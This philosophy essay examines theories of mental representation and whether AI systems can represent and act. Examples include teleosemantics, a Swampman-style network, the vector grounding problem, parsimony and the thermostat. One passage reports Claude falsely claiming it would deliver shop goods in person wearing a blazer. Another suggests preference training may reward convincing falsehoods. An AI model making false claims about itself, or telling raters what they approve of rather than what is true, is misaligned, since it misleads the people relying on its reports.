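Millikan explains a representation's content by how a system uses it. Each representation has a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. When a beaver (the producer) senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers (the consumers) dive. In a single animal, the producer might be its visual system and the consumer the system that controls its movements.

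Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives a general recipe for what a representation R represents. If a consumer responds to R with behaviour B, and the consumer's biological purpose is to achieve an end E, then R represents whatever condition C ensures that B achieves E. For example, a certain vervet monkey call (R) means "eagle" because a monkey that hears it looks up (B), which helps it to avoid capture (E) if an eagle is attacking (C).

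Papineau imagines a case in which clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the monkeys' calls. Looking up at a cloud wastes a moment, while missing an eagle can be fatal, so natural selection could favour very jumpy monkeys. The call would still mean "eagle", because it benefits the monkeys only when there is an eagle. Similarly, most sperm never fertilise an egg, yet fertilisation is their function. If the call's meaning were instead its most frequent cause, it would mean "cloud".

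Millikan's theory implies that the frog's detector represents frog food, since snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when food was there. Karen Neander's theory instead bases content on what the visual system has the function of responding to. A frog's eye cannot detect nutrition, so natural selection cannot have favoured frogs whose eyes responded to it. On her theory the content is closer to "something small, dark and moving". A frog that snaps at a drifting seed has therefore misrepresented it on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's.

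Paul Pietroski tested Millikan's theory with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets some kimu detect red, which they enjoy seeing, so each morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climb happens to keep the kimu safe, and only this safety explains why the mutation spread. On Millikan's theory, the state that red causes in a kimu therefore means something like "no snorf here". Yet the kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk up to it. Millikan accepts this consequence and replies that animals must be able to represent more than they can detect, as a tortoise does if it thinks that there is food ahead. But "red" explains the walk to the flag better than "no snorf here" does. The benefit that explains why a mechanism exists may not determine the content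 that best explains what the animal does.

Natural selection cannot be the only source of content, for people or machines. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) points out that people think about iPads, which played no part in human evolution. Millikan answers that natural selection can produce mechanisms whose products have new functions. An octopus's skin may form a pattern that no octopus has shown before, and the pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus against its current background. A learning mechanism can likewise give an inner state the function of tracking something new.

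Artefacts can have functions on this approach too, either from their makers' purposes or because people keep copying a design that works. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that training gives language models functions more directly. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its prediction errors, so the weights' function is whatever they do that explains how they reduced those errors. The comparison with evolution is loose, since training repeatedly alters one network rather than choosing among many. It holds only if selection is defined to include keeping some features of a single system and discarding others. Justin Garson has proposed a definition of this kind for brains, where experience strengthens some connections and weakens others.

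### Shea's task functions

In his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea starts from what a system does successfully. A task function is an outcome that the system produces reliably in varied circumstances, and that some process has stabilised because it was successful. That process must be evolution, learning, or a contribution to the system's own continued existence. The system achieves these outcomes by using exploitable relations between its internal states and the world, which may be correlations or, as with a map, a match between two structures. The relation that best explains how the system came to succeed determines a state's content.

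As people learn to sort unfamiliar images into groups A and B, some units in their brains might come to respond to the A images and others to the B images. These correlations enable people to sort correctly, and the rewards they receive for doing so strengthen the sorting process. The units represent the images because the correlations explain why people sort them correctly. A unit might also correlate with the hum of the projector, but it does not represent the hum because that correlation does not help people sort the images.

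Training can stabilise outcomes in an artificial network in the same way. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies Shea's approach by counting an outcome as successful if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour. Shea accepts that devices can have functions simply because people assign them, but he mostly leaves these functions aside because a designer's intentions already have content and so cannot explain how content first arises.

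Rupert (2021), in a reply to Shea also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, objects that much of what psychologists explain is neither success nor failure. People shown the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to list furniture. Some people refuse to eat faeces-shaped fudge that they know is fudge. Others throw a broken can-opener across the room. Explanations of these behaviours will probably mention representations, but it is hard to say what would count as success. For Rupert, psychology's job is to explain why behaviour departs from chance, and whether the outcome is good or bad is incidental. Shea could answer that states get their content from successful uses and keep it in other uses. Rupert doubts that Shea can give this answer, because Shea counts two states as the same kind only if the system processes them in the same way.

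Teleosemantic theories mainly explain what a state represents, and explain less about what makes it a representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that they assume a system already organised to use content, and so cannot explain how the first representations appeared. This makes the theories less useful to a sceptic who claims that a machine's states represent nothing because they lack the right history. That claim requires history to be a condition for representing anything, not just a way to determine whether a frog's state represents a fly or frog food.

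### Two networks with identical weights

Davidson devised the best-known challenge to historical theories, although he held a historical theory of content himself. In 1987 he imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman would talk like Davidson and fool his friends. But no part of Swampman is a product of evolution or learning, so on a teleosemantic theory he has no beliefs, desires or perceptions.

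Neural networks allow a tidier version. Suppose engineers train network A to brake a car on icy roads. One of its internal units comes to fire when the camera shows ice, and the firing applies the brakes. Someone else types in random numbers as the weights of network B, and by an incredible accident they match A's exactly. Two cars, one controlled by each network, then reach a stretch of wet, shiny tarmac with no ice. The same unit fires with the same strength in both networks, and both cars brake.

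On a historical theory, A has misrepresented the road as icy, but B has made no mistake, because its unit never acquired the function of tracking ice. For the same reason, B's unit does not represent ice even when the road is frozen.

The accident is essential to the example. If the typist had copied the numbers from a printout of A, the numbers would be in B because they had worked in A, and B could inherit A's functions, much as a heart has its function because of earlier hearts. A sensible historical theory has to allow such inheritance, since companies run many copies of the same trained model without training each one separately. If the typist were instead an engineer who had worked out what every weight would do, B would be a designed device like the thermostat.

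In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) agree with historical accounts that a language model would lack content if its random starting weights happened to match those of a trained model. They argue that nothing would make some of its outputs correct and others incorrect, though even a short period of further training would begin to give it content. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea likewise denies that a newly formed Swampman would have settled content.

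Defenders of historical theories have two main replies to people who find this absurd. One is that the intuition is unreliable. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard assembling an exact replica of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" does not move with the amount of fuel. People are inclined to call the gauge broken, even though nobody made it to measure anything. The other reply is that intuition does not decide what a thing really is. A liquid that looked and tasted exactly like water but was not H₂O would not be water. Representation might similarly have a hidden nature that is historical.

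Jerry Fodor argued that a science should classify things by their causal powers, and Swampman's brain has the same powers as Davidson's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that biology does not follow this rule. The failed kidneys of a person on dialysis are still kidneys, although they have lost the powers of healthy ones.

These replies show that a historical concept of representation is defensible. But theories of action introduced representations to explain behaviour, and A's unit explains its car's braking no better than B's does. An engineer who wanted to predict or change what either car will do next would need the same facts about both. History explains how each network came to have a unit that connects ice with braking, through training in A and by luck in B. The example gives a sceptic little support in any case, because the neural networks people actually use get their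 weights from training.

### Training history or present use

The conference paper *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that a system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something, regardless of how its network got its weights. ("Etiological" functions depend on a thing's history, and "metasemantics" is the study of what gives states their content.) A chatbot that a company offers for answering factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded predicting text.

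Engineers usually do not know what the parts of a neural network do, so they can hardly intend a particular unit to track ice. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts therefore have no functions that come from anyone's intentions. The paper replies with the case of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals contribute to that by forming the plates. Similarly, a unit can have the function of tracking ice because tracking ice helps the network do what its users want.

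The two approaches can disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose a company trains a network to find snow in satellite photographs, and a ski resort later uses it to report which slopes are open. The network reports snow on a slope where a thin layer covers bare rock. The report is correct by the standard of the network's training, since there is snow, but wrong by the standard of the resort's use, since nobody can ski there.

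The paper favors deployment functions because researchers who study the insides of AI systems mostly want to know why a system fails at its current task. This is a good reason when the purpose is repair. Deployment functions would also give network B content as soon as someone used it to brake a car, which removes the strange contrast with network A.

However, they raise a serious problem for machine agency. If a system's content depends on what its users want from it, that content is derived, as Searle said of all computer symbols. Shea's reason for setting aside designers' intentions also applies to users' wants. A defender could deny that agents need content of their own, but this concedes that the machine's content is derived. Anyone who wants to answer Searle directly would do better to ground content in the system's training history.

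People also choose what a network's training rewards, but that choice alone does not make the resulting content theirs. Similarly, a handler chooses to reward a sniffer dog for finding explosives, but the dog's response to the smell is still its own.

### Language models and the vector grounding problem

A network that learns from photographs at least receives something from the scenes they show, but a language model trained on text alone receives only words. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the same problem in programs that manipulate symbols. He compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where looking up a word leads only to more unfamiliar words and never to the things they refer to. Language models process long lists of numbers called vectors, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call their version the vector grounding problem.

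They distinguish five things that researchers mean by "grounding". The word "dog" might connect to actual dogs, to images or movements, to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers, or to entries in a database. Only a connection to actual dogs solves Harnad's problem, because the others link one representation to another whose content also needs explaining. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that this is the relevant kind of grounding but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

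Coelho Mollo and Millière combine information and function to argue that language models can have content of their own:

1. People write about a world they live in, so their text carries information about that world.
2. After learning to predict text, a model goes through further training in which people compare its answers and prefer the more accurate ones.
3. This training preserves internal states that carry information about the world, because they help to produce accurate answers.
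4. So those states acquire the function of carrying that information, and they misrepresent when they fail to.

Step 1 relies on indirect information, as does much human thought. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they have learned about it from others. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* rejects Step 1, arguing that models trained on text have no information about what words refer to and so cannot intend to refer to anything. The claim about information is hard to accept on the definition given earlier. If a sentence saying that it rained in Paris makes it more likely that it did, the sentence carries information about the rain, regardless of who reads it. This does not settle whether a model can intend anything.

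Step 3 is more vulnerable. The people who compare answers reward what they *believe* to be accurate, so a convincing falsehood earns the same reward as a truth. The model's states might then have the function of tracking what these people will approve of rather than what is true, just as the frog's might have the function of tracking small, dark, moving things rather than food. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard worries about exactly which content a state has as misplaced in a scientific theory, but this one affects whether the content is about the world or only about the people judging the answers. The argument is strongest where training checks answers against the facts, for example by running a program to see whether it works.

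They also argue, more cautiously, that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough. Many different sentences can describe the same situation, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main example is a small model that was trained on written records of the board game Othello and developed internal states that track the pieces' positions. They expect this to happen only in limited areas, because few subjects have rules as strict as a board game's.

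Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that a late and fairly minor stage of training could determine whether a model's states have content, when models are already impressive before that stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content and being impressive are unrelated. Very simple animals have states with content, and a system could produce impressive text without having such states.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a language model to represent the world. If engineers attach a language model to a robot only to turn spoken requests into commands, the robot's movements do not change what the model's states were selected to do. In a later post about the paper, they treat newer robots differently, because training that combines images, language and the results of movement can preserve internal states because they help the robot to change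 its surroundings successfully. Even so, the content of artificial states may not match any human concept, since the pressures of training are so unlike those that shaped human minds.

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on that post, asks why the same reasoning would not apply to a PID controller, a standard feedback device that keeps a temperature or speed steady. If engineers tune the controller by trial and error, keeping the settings that work, its internal signals would seem to acquire functions too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they claim only that some internal states have content, not that a system with such states has a mind or acts.

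## What it means to call an account of representation unparsimonious

Historical theories of content require selection or learning in a system's past, Davidson's account requires language, and the phenomenal view requires experience. Cibralic and Mattingly call conditions like these unparsimonious because they think explaining action does not require them. Most people agree that a simpler account is better, other things being equal, but "simpler" can mean at least four things, and an account that is simpler in one way may be more complicated in another.

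### Four kinds of parsimony

One kind of parsimony concerns definitions, which should leave out whatever doesn't help explain the thing being defined. Even if every lock in a town were brass, a locksmith would have no reason to mention brass in defining "lock", because brass is not what keeps the doors shut. Cibralic and Mattingly's complaint is mainly about this kind of parsimony.

Ockham's razor favours theories that posit fewer kinds of entity. Removing a requirement from a definition can have the opposite effect. If "representation" no longer implies consciousness, for example, the world contains just as many conscious states as before, but many more things count as having representations.

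Morgan's Canon concerns what to ascribe to a particular creature. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote in 1894 that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Suppose a vervet monkey gives its leopard call and the other monkeys climb trees. The call may be a reflex, the monkey may want the others to climb, or it may want them to *believe* that there is a leopard. These explanations illustrate what Daniel Dennett called zero-order, first-order and second-order intentionality. *Parsimony and models of animal minds* (Sober, 2012) credits this distinction with much of Dennett's influence on scientists. Morgan's Canon favours the reflex explanation unless something in the monkey's behaviour rules it out.

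People also value unification, which means having a single account that covers many cases, such as humans, animals and machines. Which details an account should leave out then depends on the cases it covers. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, gives the example of eyes. Vertebrates detect light with one kind of cell, while insects and molluscs use another, with the opposite electrical response. An account of vertebrate vision should describe the vertebrate cells, but an account of vision in all animals should not require them. Similarly, a condition might belong in an account of human belief but not in one that also covers machines.

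### The dog that looks ashamed

Unification and Morgan's Canon can conflict. A dog caught chewing a shoe avoids its owner's eyes. For Morgan, as *Revisiting Morgan's Canon* explains, the simplest explanation would be that the dog knew it had done wrong and felt ashamed. This explains the dog's behaviour in the same way as a child's. The Canon instead favours a less sophisticated state than shame, something like a learned habit of looking away when people sound angry, but then the same behaviour has one explanation in children and another in dogs.

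Morgan meant his rule to work against simple explanations of the first sort, but by the early twentieth century psychologists were treating it as a principle of simplicity. *Morgan's Canon*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that this is still the dominant reading. According to the historian Gregory Radick, whose work the article describes, Morgan himself first defended the rule with Max Müller's claim that reason requires language. When research on animal communication cast doubt on that claim, Morgan argued that evolution can produce very different minds, so nobody should assume that a dog's mind is like a person's.

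That is a reason to demand evidence before ascribing shame to a dog, but not to prefer habit as the explanation. Fitzpatrick notes in *Against Morgan's Canon* that the rule remains influential in the study of animals despite many critiques. In 2008 he proposed demanding evidence for every explanation, whether it appeals to a higher or a lower faculty. If the evidence favours neither shame nor habit, researchers should suspend judgement.

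Sober finds a better justification for unification in the statistics of model selection. A model with many adjustable parameters can fit chance patterns in the data and so predict new data badly. A common rule, the Akaike information criterion, in effect scores a model by its log-likelihood, a measure of fit, minus its number of parameters. Suppose a model uses the same four parameters to explain how dogs and children react to scolding, and its log-likelihood is −52. A rival model with four separate parameters for each species fits slightly better, at −50. The shared model still scores higher, at −56 to the rival's −58. If separate parameters had improved the fit to −45, the rival would have scored higher, at −53.

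Unification is therefore valuable because it tends to improve prediction, but good enough data can outweigh it. Counting parameters does not support the Canon in the same way, because the Canon is a preference about which *kinds* of parameter a model contains. *The Varieties of Parsimony in Psychology* points out that psychologists have had no systematic way of settling conflicts between claims about parsimony, and proposes one based on Sober's earlier view of what such claims mean. A critic who calls an account of representation unparsimonious needs to say which kind of parsimony it lacks and why that kind matters.

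### The parsimony argument

Cibralic and Mattingly's complaint suggests the following argument:

1. A concept should contain only what its explanatory role needs.
2. The role of the concept of representation is to explain action.
3. Explaining action does not need consciousness, language or a history of selection.
4. So the concept of representation should not contain them.

This argument is about a definition, and Morgan's Canon does not support it. The Canon may even make the argument's conclusion harder to apply to machines, because it rules out ascribing representations to a machine if something simpler explains its behavior.

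Premise 1 is not true of every concept people use. About 4% of people report little or no ability to picture things in their minds, a condition called aphantasia. They can still do well on tasks that most people solve by mentally rotating an object, and they tend to be slower but more accurate. Shevlin points out that we say they do these tasks without imagery, rather than with an unusual kind of imagery. The concept of imagery therefore covers how people do something as well as what they can do.

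Shevlin calls such concepts "deep". He thinks belief is comparatively "shallow", because people ascribe beliefs mainly from patterns of behaviour. For example, if a friend avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming, people say the friend believes eating meat is wrong, without knowing anything about the friend's brain. If representation is a deep concept, a system could do everything representations are supposed to explain and still have none.

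A defender can answer that premise 1 recommends a concept for a particular purpose and does not describe ordinary usage. But this recommendation is hard to follow without knowing what explanations of cognition require. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, argue that nobody yet knows which properties will figure in those explanations. They use this uncertainty to defend scientists' loose use of the word "representation" against philosophers who want to restrict it. The uncertainty is also a reason not to remove properties from the concept too early.

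The way scientists explain behaviour gives Premise 3 good support. Psychologists routinely appeal to unconscious perception and motives, and researchers explain what insects do without assuming that insects are conscious. An engineer can explain why a network brakes on ice without knowing whether its weights came from training or from luck. However, Premise 3 depends on counting such things as a cat's stalking or a driver's braking as actions. Someone who thinks that real action requires conscious control will say that these explanations account only for behaviour, and persuading that person would take a separate argument about what action is.

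Premise 2 is the weakest if it means that explaining action is the *only* role of representation. People dream, daydream and remember things without acting on them. In a talk abstract, the neuroscientist John Krakauer treats representation as something to be explained, because people need it to contemplate black holes or imagine Narnia. He also thinks that most intelligent behaviour does not involve representation. An Arctic fox, for example, can survive on ice without wondering what ice is. On this view, representation explains a kind of thinking, and much of action needs another explanation.

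Scientists also use the concept of representation to direct their attention. Light from a face triggers activity in the eye and then in several stages of the brain before a cell in a face-sensitive area fires. The cell's firing depends on every step, but researchers describe the cell as representing the face and ignore the steps in between. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) argues that without this way of talking, researchers would have no convenient justification for focusing on the distant cause.

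Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* describes a related use. Someone who found a computer on a beach could work out its wiring by treating its electrical states as 1s and 0s. Researchers have done something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the movements of the sun and moon. They treat one of its parts, a pin that slides in a slot, as a representation of the moon's uneven motion. This helps them understand the pin and model the gears without deciding whether the pin "really" represents anything.

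The argument still works if premise 2 concerns only the concept of representation that a theory of action uses, since such a theory can ignore what representation does in dreams or in the study of gears. But it then supports only the weaker conclusion that a theory of action could manage with a leaner concept, which someone still has to supply. A theory built on that concept must do what the old one did, such as explain why the woman flips a switch when the bulb has burned out, and distinguish a climber who lets go of a rope intentionally from one whose nerves make him lose his grip.

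### Removing representation as well

The same reasoning could remove much more than consciousness. If a concept should contain only what explains action, perhaps a causal account of an agent's inner workings is enough, without adding that any of its states stands for something.

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder made this case with James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine. When the engine slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens. Van Gelder argued that the angle of the arms does not represent the engine's speed. He thought a state counts as a representation only if calling it one helps to explain the system, and standard explanations of the governor never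 mention representations.

Van Gelder contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed and calculate how far to move the valve. Watt's governor has no such sequence of steps. The arm angle and the engine speed constantly affect each other, and he thought that representation was the wrong concept for a relationship this close.

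Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that it doesn't matter whether engineers use the word "representation". The valve cannot respond to the engine's speed directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into something the valve could use. To understand why the device works, one has to know that the arms register speed. Van Gelder also objected that the arms lag behind the engine, so their angle does not correlate exactly with its speed. Bechtel answers that a representation can be late and therefore partly wrong.

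Bechtel is right that the Watt governor's arms carry information about the engine's speed and that the valve depends on this information, but an engineer can say so without calling the arms' angle correct or incorrect. Equations that describe how the angle lags behind the speed already predict what the engine will do, and calling the lag a misrepresentation does not improve the prediction. Yet the possibility of being wrong was supposed to distinguish a representation from any other link in a causal chain, so a strict enough demand for parsimony removes the feature that makes something a representation.

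Krakauer and the philosopher William Ramsey raise a similar doubt about brains in a 2026 paper. They criticise *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the evidence neuroscientists use to show that some brain activity represents a feature of the world. The activity should respond to the feature, respond to little else, stay the same when other things change, and affect later processing. A cell that fires for faces from every angle, and helps the animal recognise them, would do well on these criteria.

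According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Krakauer and Ramsey reply that a "causal mediator" explanation has the same benefits. The face causes the cell to fire, and the firing causes what happens next. If a researcher silences the cell and the animal stops recognising faces, this shows that the cell is necessary for recognising them, but not that it stands for anything. Similarly, in the reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light, a nerve signal varies with the brightness and controls the muscle, yet few people feel any need to say that the signal could be mistaken.

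In *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, a preprint of their argument, Krakauer and Ramsey accept representations at higher levels of cognition and deny only that there is good evidence for them in the activity of neurons. They think such evidence should depend partly on how higher-level operations use a state. Ramsey has long demanded that anyone who posits a representation explain how it functions as a representation in the system.

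Research on rats in mazes suggests when representations help to explain behaviour. In 1948 Edward Tolman proposed, from behaviour alone, that rats have "cognitive maps". In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found brain cells that seemed to register where a rat was. Aizawa, in *Evidence for Representation*, uses this history to defend inferring unseen states from the behaviour they would explain. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner had objected that such explanations are too easy, because a psychologist can invent whatever inner ideas fit the behaviour. Aizawa concedes that nobody has worked out the limits of this kind of inference. Still, positing a map can be justified if it predicts something new. An animal that takes an efficient route home from an unfamiliar spot cannot be repeating a route it has learned. If an inner state has parts that correspond to places, an error in the state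 should also send the animal to a particular wrong place, so the possibility of error helps to predict what the animal does.

### Egan's deflationary account

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan (2018) keeps the vehicles of representation but gives their content a lesser role. She explains the difference between vehicles and content with a machine that adds. One mapping groups the machine's physical states into symbols, such as "2", "3" and "5". Another assigns numbers to the symbols. The states for "2" and "3" together cause the machine to enter the state for "5". These physical states and their effects are real whether or not anyone interprets them.

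Egan thinks that theories of the brain have a similar structure. Their "theory proper" specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the steps and structures it uses, and the normal correlations between its states and things in the environment. She argues that this is enough to explain why the mechanism succeeds or fails. She calls the claim that a state represents a fly or an edge an "intentional gloss", which helps people follow the theory and connect it to the ability they wanted to explain. The gloss can also stand in for details that scientists have yet to discover.

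Her account easily resolves the dispute about the frog. A biologist studying how frogs live in their environment can say that the detector represents flies. Another who studies the frog's visual system can say that it represents small, dark, moving things. Neither has to be mistaken, because what the detector is said to represent depends on what each is trying to explain. Once a biologist has chosen to say that it represents flies, the detector can misrepresent a seed as a fly.

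Egan considers the objection that she has explained representation away, and answers that successful reductions often seem to do this. Biochemistry, for example, explains life without a special life force, and biologists do not regard this as a failure. But *life* remains a useful concept in biology, while Egan holds that content does not causally explain anything. If she is right, the parsimony argument should remove content from the theory of action, as well as consciousness and language.

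*Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* disputes this and argues that content is sometimes part of the theory proper and can feature in causal explanations. This view has some support, because Egan already includes correlations between inner states and the world in the theory proper. On Shea's account, the correlations that explain a system's success determine what its states represent. If Shea is right, Egan's theory proper already includes the basis of content and leaves out only the word "content". She could reply that several correlations may explain the same success, and that people have to choose among them according to their interests.

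In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies doubt that realism about vehicles and pragmatism about content fit together. One source of tension is that Egan counts a state as a representational vehicle only if the theory assigns it a content. The state's causal role is real regardless, but whether the state is a representation then seems to depend partly on the theorist.

Experiments on neural networks can show that a state has the causal role a theory gives it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the theory of causal abstraction to check whether changes to a simple model match changes to the real system. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think it first adds two of them and stores the result. They run it on 3 + 5 + 1 and copy the state that supposedly holds 8. They then run it on 1 + 2 + 4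 and replace the state that supposedly holds 3 with the copy. If the hypothesis is right, the answer changes from 7 to 12. Geiger and colleagues link the value of such descriptions to generalisation and prediction, so this one is worth keeping if it continues to predict the results for new numbers. Egan could accept all of this, since the numbers belong to her mathematical description. The dispute is over whether they stand for something outside the network, such as prices or distances.

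Egan's view creates a problem for both sides of the debate about machines. Sceptics say that people supply the content of a computer's states, while brains have content of their own. If theorists also supply the content of the brain states that neuroscience describes, this contrast disappears. But a defender of machine agency cannot then say that content is what makes a machine's states explain its actions.

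### Does a mechanistic description make psychology redundant?

Sceptics about AI often argue similarly that a complete description of an LLM's calculations makes talk of its beliefs and goals superfluous. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge has described an LLM as "just a statistical algorithm", and Scott Aaronson has named this style of argument "justaism". Shevlin calls the underlying inference the architectural redundancy argument.

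He replies with a distinction that the vision scientist David Marr drew in 1982. Marr thought that researchers should describe an information-processing system at three levels:

- The computational level gives its purpose. For example, the human sense of temperature monitors whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold.
- The algorithmic level gives the procedure, which here compares signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells.
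- The implementational level describes the physical parts, such as nerves in the skin and the brain regions they reach.

Learning which nerves carry the signals does not make it false or pointless to say that a person is checking whether the room is too hot. This supports List's point that an account of an LLM's low-level calculations, such as its matrix multiplications, does not rule out an account of its goals. Brains also have a complete lower-level description, so if such a description made beliefs redundant, people would have no beliefs either.

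This reply removes an objection to psychological explanation but does not show that LLMs need it. As Shevlin notes, Marr's levels did not include a psychological one. Aguilera Dreyse (2013), in *Mindedness*, argues that philosophers often face a false dilemma between explaining behaviour physically and explaining it psychologically. He thinks that some insects and machines need a computational explanation but give no grounds for ascribing a mind. If he is right, a sceptic can concede that describing an LLM as matrix multiplication leaves something out, but still hold that a computational explanation can supply it without mentioning beliefs or desires. Whether LLMs need psychological explanation depends on whether descriptions in terms of beliefs and goals predict things that a purely computational description would miss.

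Shevlin thinks a different kind of redundancy is more serious. LLMs learn from text in which people constantly describe their feelings and beliefs, so one would expect a model to say "I'm worried" whether or not it is worried. This explanation gives a separate cause for the words, rather than describing the same process at another level, so the words are poor evidence of worry. Models also say false things about themselves. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its offices, Claude said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

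The same doubt applies less to what a system does over many steps. Researchers can infer little about a system's goals from its false promise to wear a blazer, but they could infer more if it consistently adjusted prices to make a profit. Shevlin thinks this kind of stable behaviour could justify ascribing belief-like and desire-like states to LLMs, even if they have no emotions or bodily sensations.

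Shevlin does not want to extend the same account to every machine whose behaviour people can predict in this way. A chess computer seems to believe that its queen is in danger, but its "beliefs" concern only chess, while an LLM can combine information about almost any subject. He suspects that anything human beliefs share with a chess computer's states would be too general to explain much. The appeal of unification is therefore limited, because an account can cover more systems by saying less about each.

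## Cibralic and Mattingly's minimal account and the thermostat

Beba Cibralic and James Mattingly's "Machine agency and representation" (published online in 2022 and in print in 2024) gives an account of representation that few others match in the range of systems it covers. They grant that there may be something to the requirement that agents have representations, but they think it badly misguided to conclude that AI systems cannot be agents. They discard the idea that representation is a *mental* phenomenon, among other features they consider unnecessary for explaining action.

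Cibralic and Mattingly use "representation" to mean whatever a thermostat does with its thermometer. The thermostat is disposed to respond if the reading strays outside a set range. They think this minimal account is enough to support the claim that AI systems act, own their actions and bear responsibility. Mattingly and Cibralic's 2025 textbook has a chapter on a minimalist theory of machine agency, followed by chapters on how computers implement agency and on biology and brains, and a separate chapter on responsibility later in the book.

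### How the thermostat works

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. It turns the heating on when its thermometer falls below 19 and off when it rises above 21. Between those limits it leaves the heating as it is, so that the boiler doesn't keep starting and stopping. The thermometer is a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so it bends as the temperature changes. If the room is at 18 degrees, the bend closes a switch and the heating starts. The heating is still on when the room reaches 20, and stops just above 21. When the room cools back to 20, the heating is off.

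The vehicle is the bend of the strip. At 18 degrees, it might have the descriptive content "the room is below 19 degrees". The position of the dial might be a directive representation with the content "keep the room at about 20 degrees". The thermostat's disposition is what it would do at each reading. It has this disposition even on a mild day when the reading never leaves the range, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it.

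Cibralic and Mattingly define the disposition by the thermometer's state, not the room's. The table shows why this matters when something goes wrong. In the second and fourth cases, the heating is initially off.

| Situation | Room | Reading | Result | Is the reading right about the room? | Is it right about the air around the sensor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 18° | 18° | Heating comes on | Yes | Yes |
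| Sensor reads 3° too high | 17° | 20° | Heating stays off | No | No |
| Someone holds a candle under the sensor | 18° | 25° | Heating goes off | No | Yes |
| Someone has cut the wire to the boiler | 17° | 17° | Switch closes, but no heat follows | Yes | Yes |

With the faulty sensor, the heating comes on only when the room falls below 16 degrees and goes off when it rises above 18, so the occupants are always cold. Yet the thermostat's disposition is intact, since it still acts whenever the thermometer's reading is outside the range. If the strip's bend represented only the thermometer's state, the bend could never be wrong. The disposition alone does not establish that the bend represents the room's temperature.

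A purpose could establish this. On Papineau's account, a state represents whatever condition makes the response to it succeed. Turning on the heating brings the room back to a comfortable temperature only if the room is cold, so a low reading represents a cold room. But this account adds a purpose to the disposition, and a household thermostat gets its purpose from the people who made and bought it. Anyone who holds that the thermostat's states can be in error therefore has to explain why a purpose that comes from other people is acceptable.

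A thermostat with a cut wire is like the woman who flips a switch when the bulb has burned out. Her belief and desire explain her movement although no light follows, and the thermostat's reading and setting explain why it closes its switch although no heat follows. A minimal account can therefore explain at least some behaviour that fails, and the need to explain such behaviour was one reason for bringing representations into the theory of action. But the account has to describe the disposition carefully, because a thermostat with a cut wire is still disposed to close its switch but no longer disposed to heat the room.

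### McCarthy, Searle and Dennett on thermostats

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had already gone further and ascribed *beliefs* to thermostats. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he described a device like the one above, which acts when the temperature is a degree above or below the setting. He gave it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heating is on. It also does not understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

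McCarthy thought that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. He admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. But he saw a modest benefit in doing so, because thermostats measure temperature in many different ways and the description in terms of beliefs stays much the same across them.

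McCarthy also had a rule of economy. If two sets of beliefs explain a machine's outputs and changes of state equally well, and one set contains everything in the other plus extra beliefs, the smaller set is better. Under this rule, stones have no beliefs. But describing mistakes can require more beliefs. To allow for errors in the thermometer, he would ascribe to the thermostat one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be.

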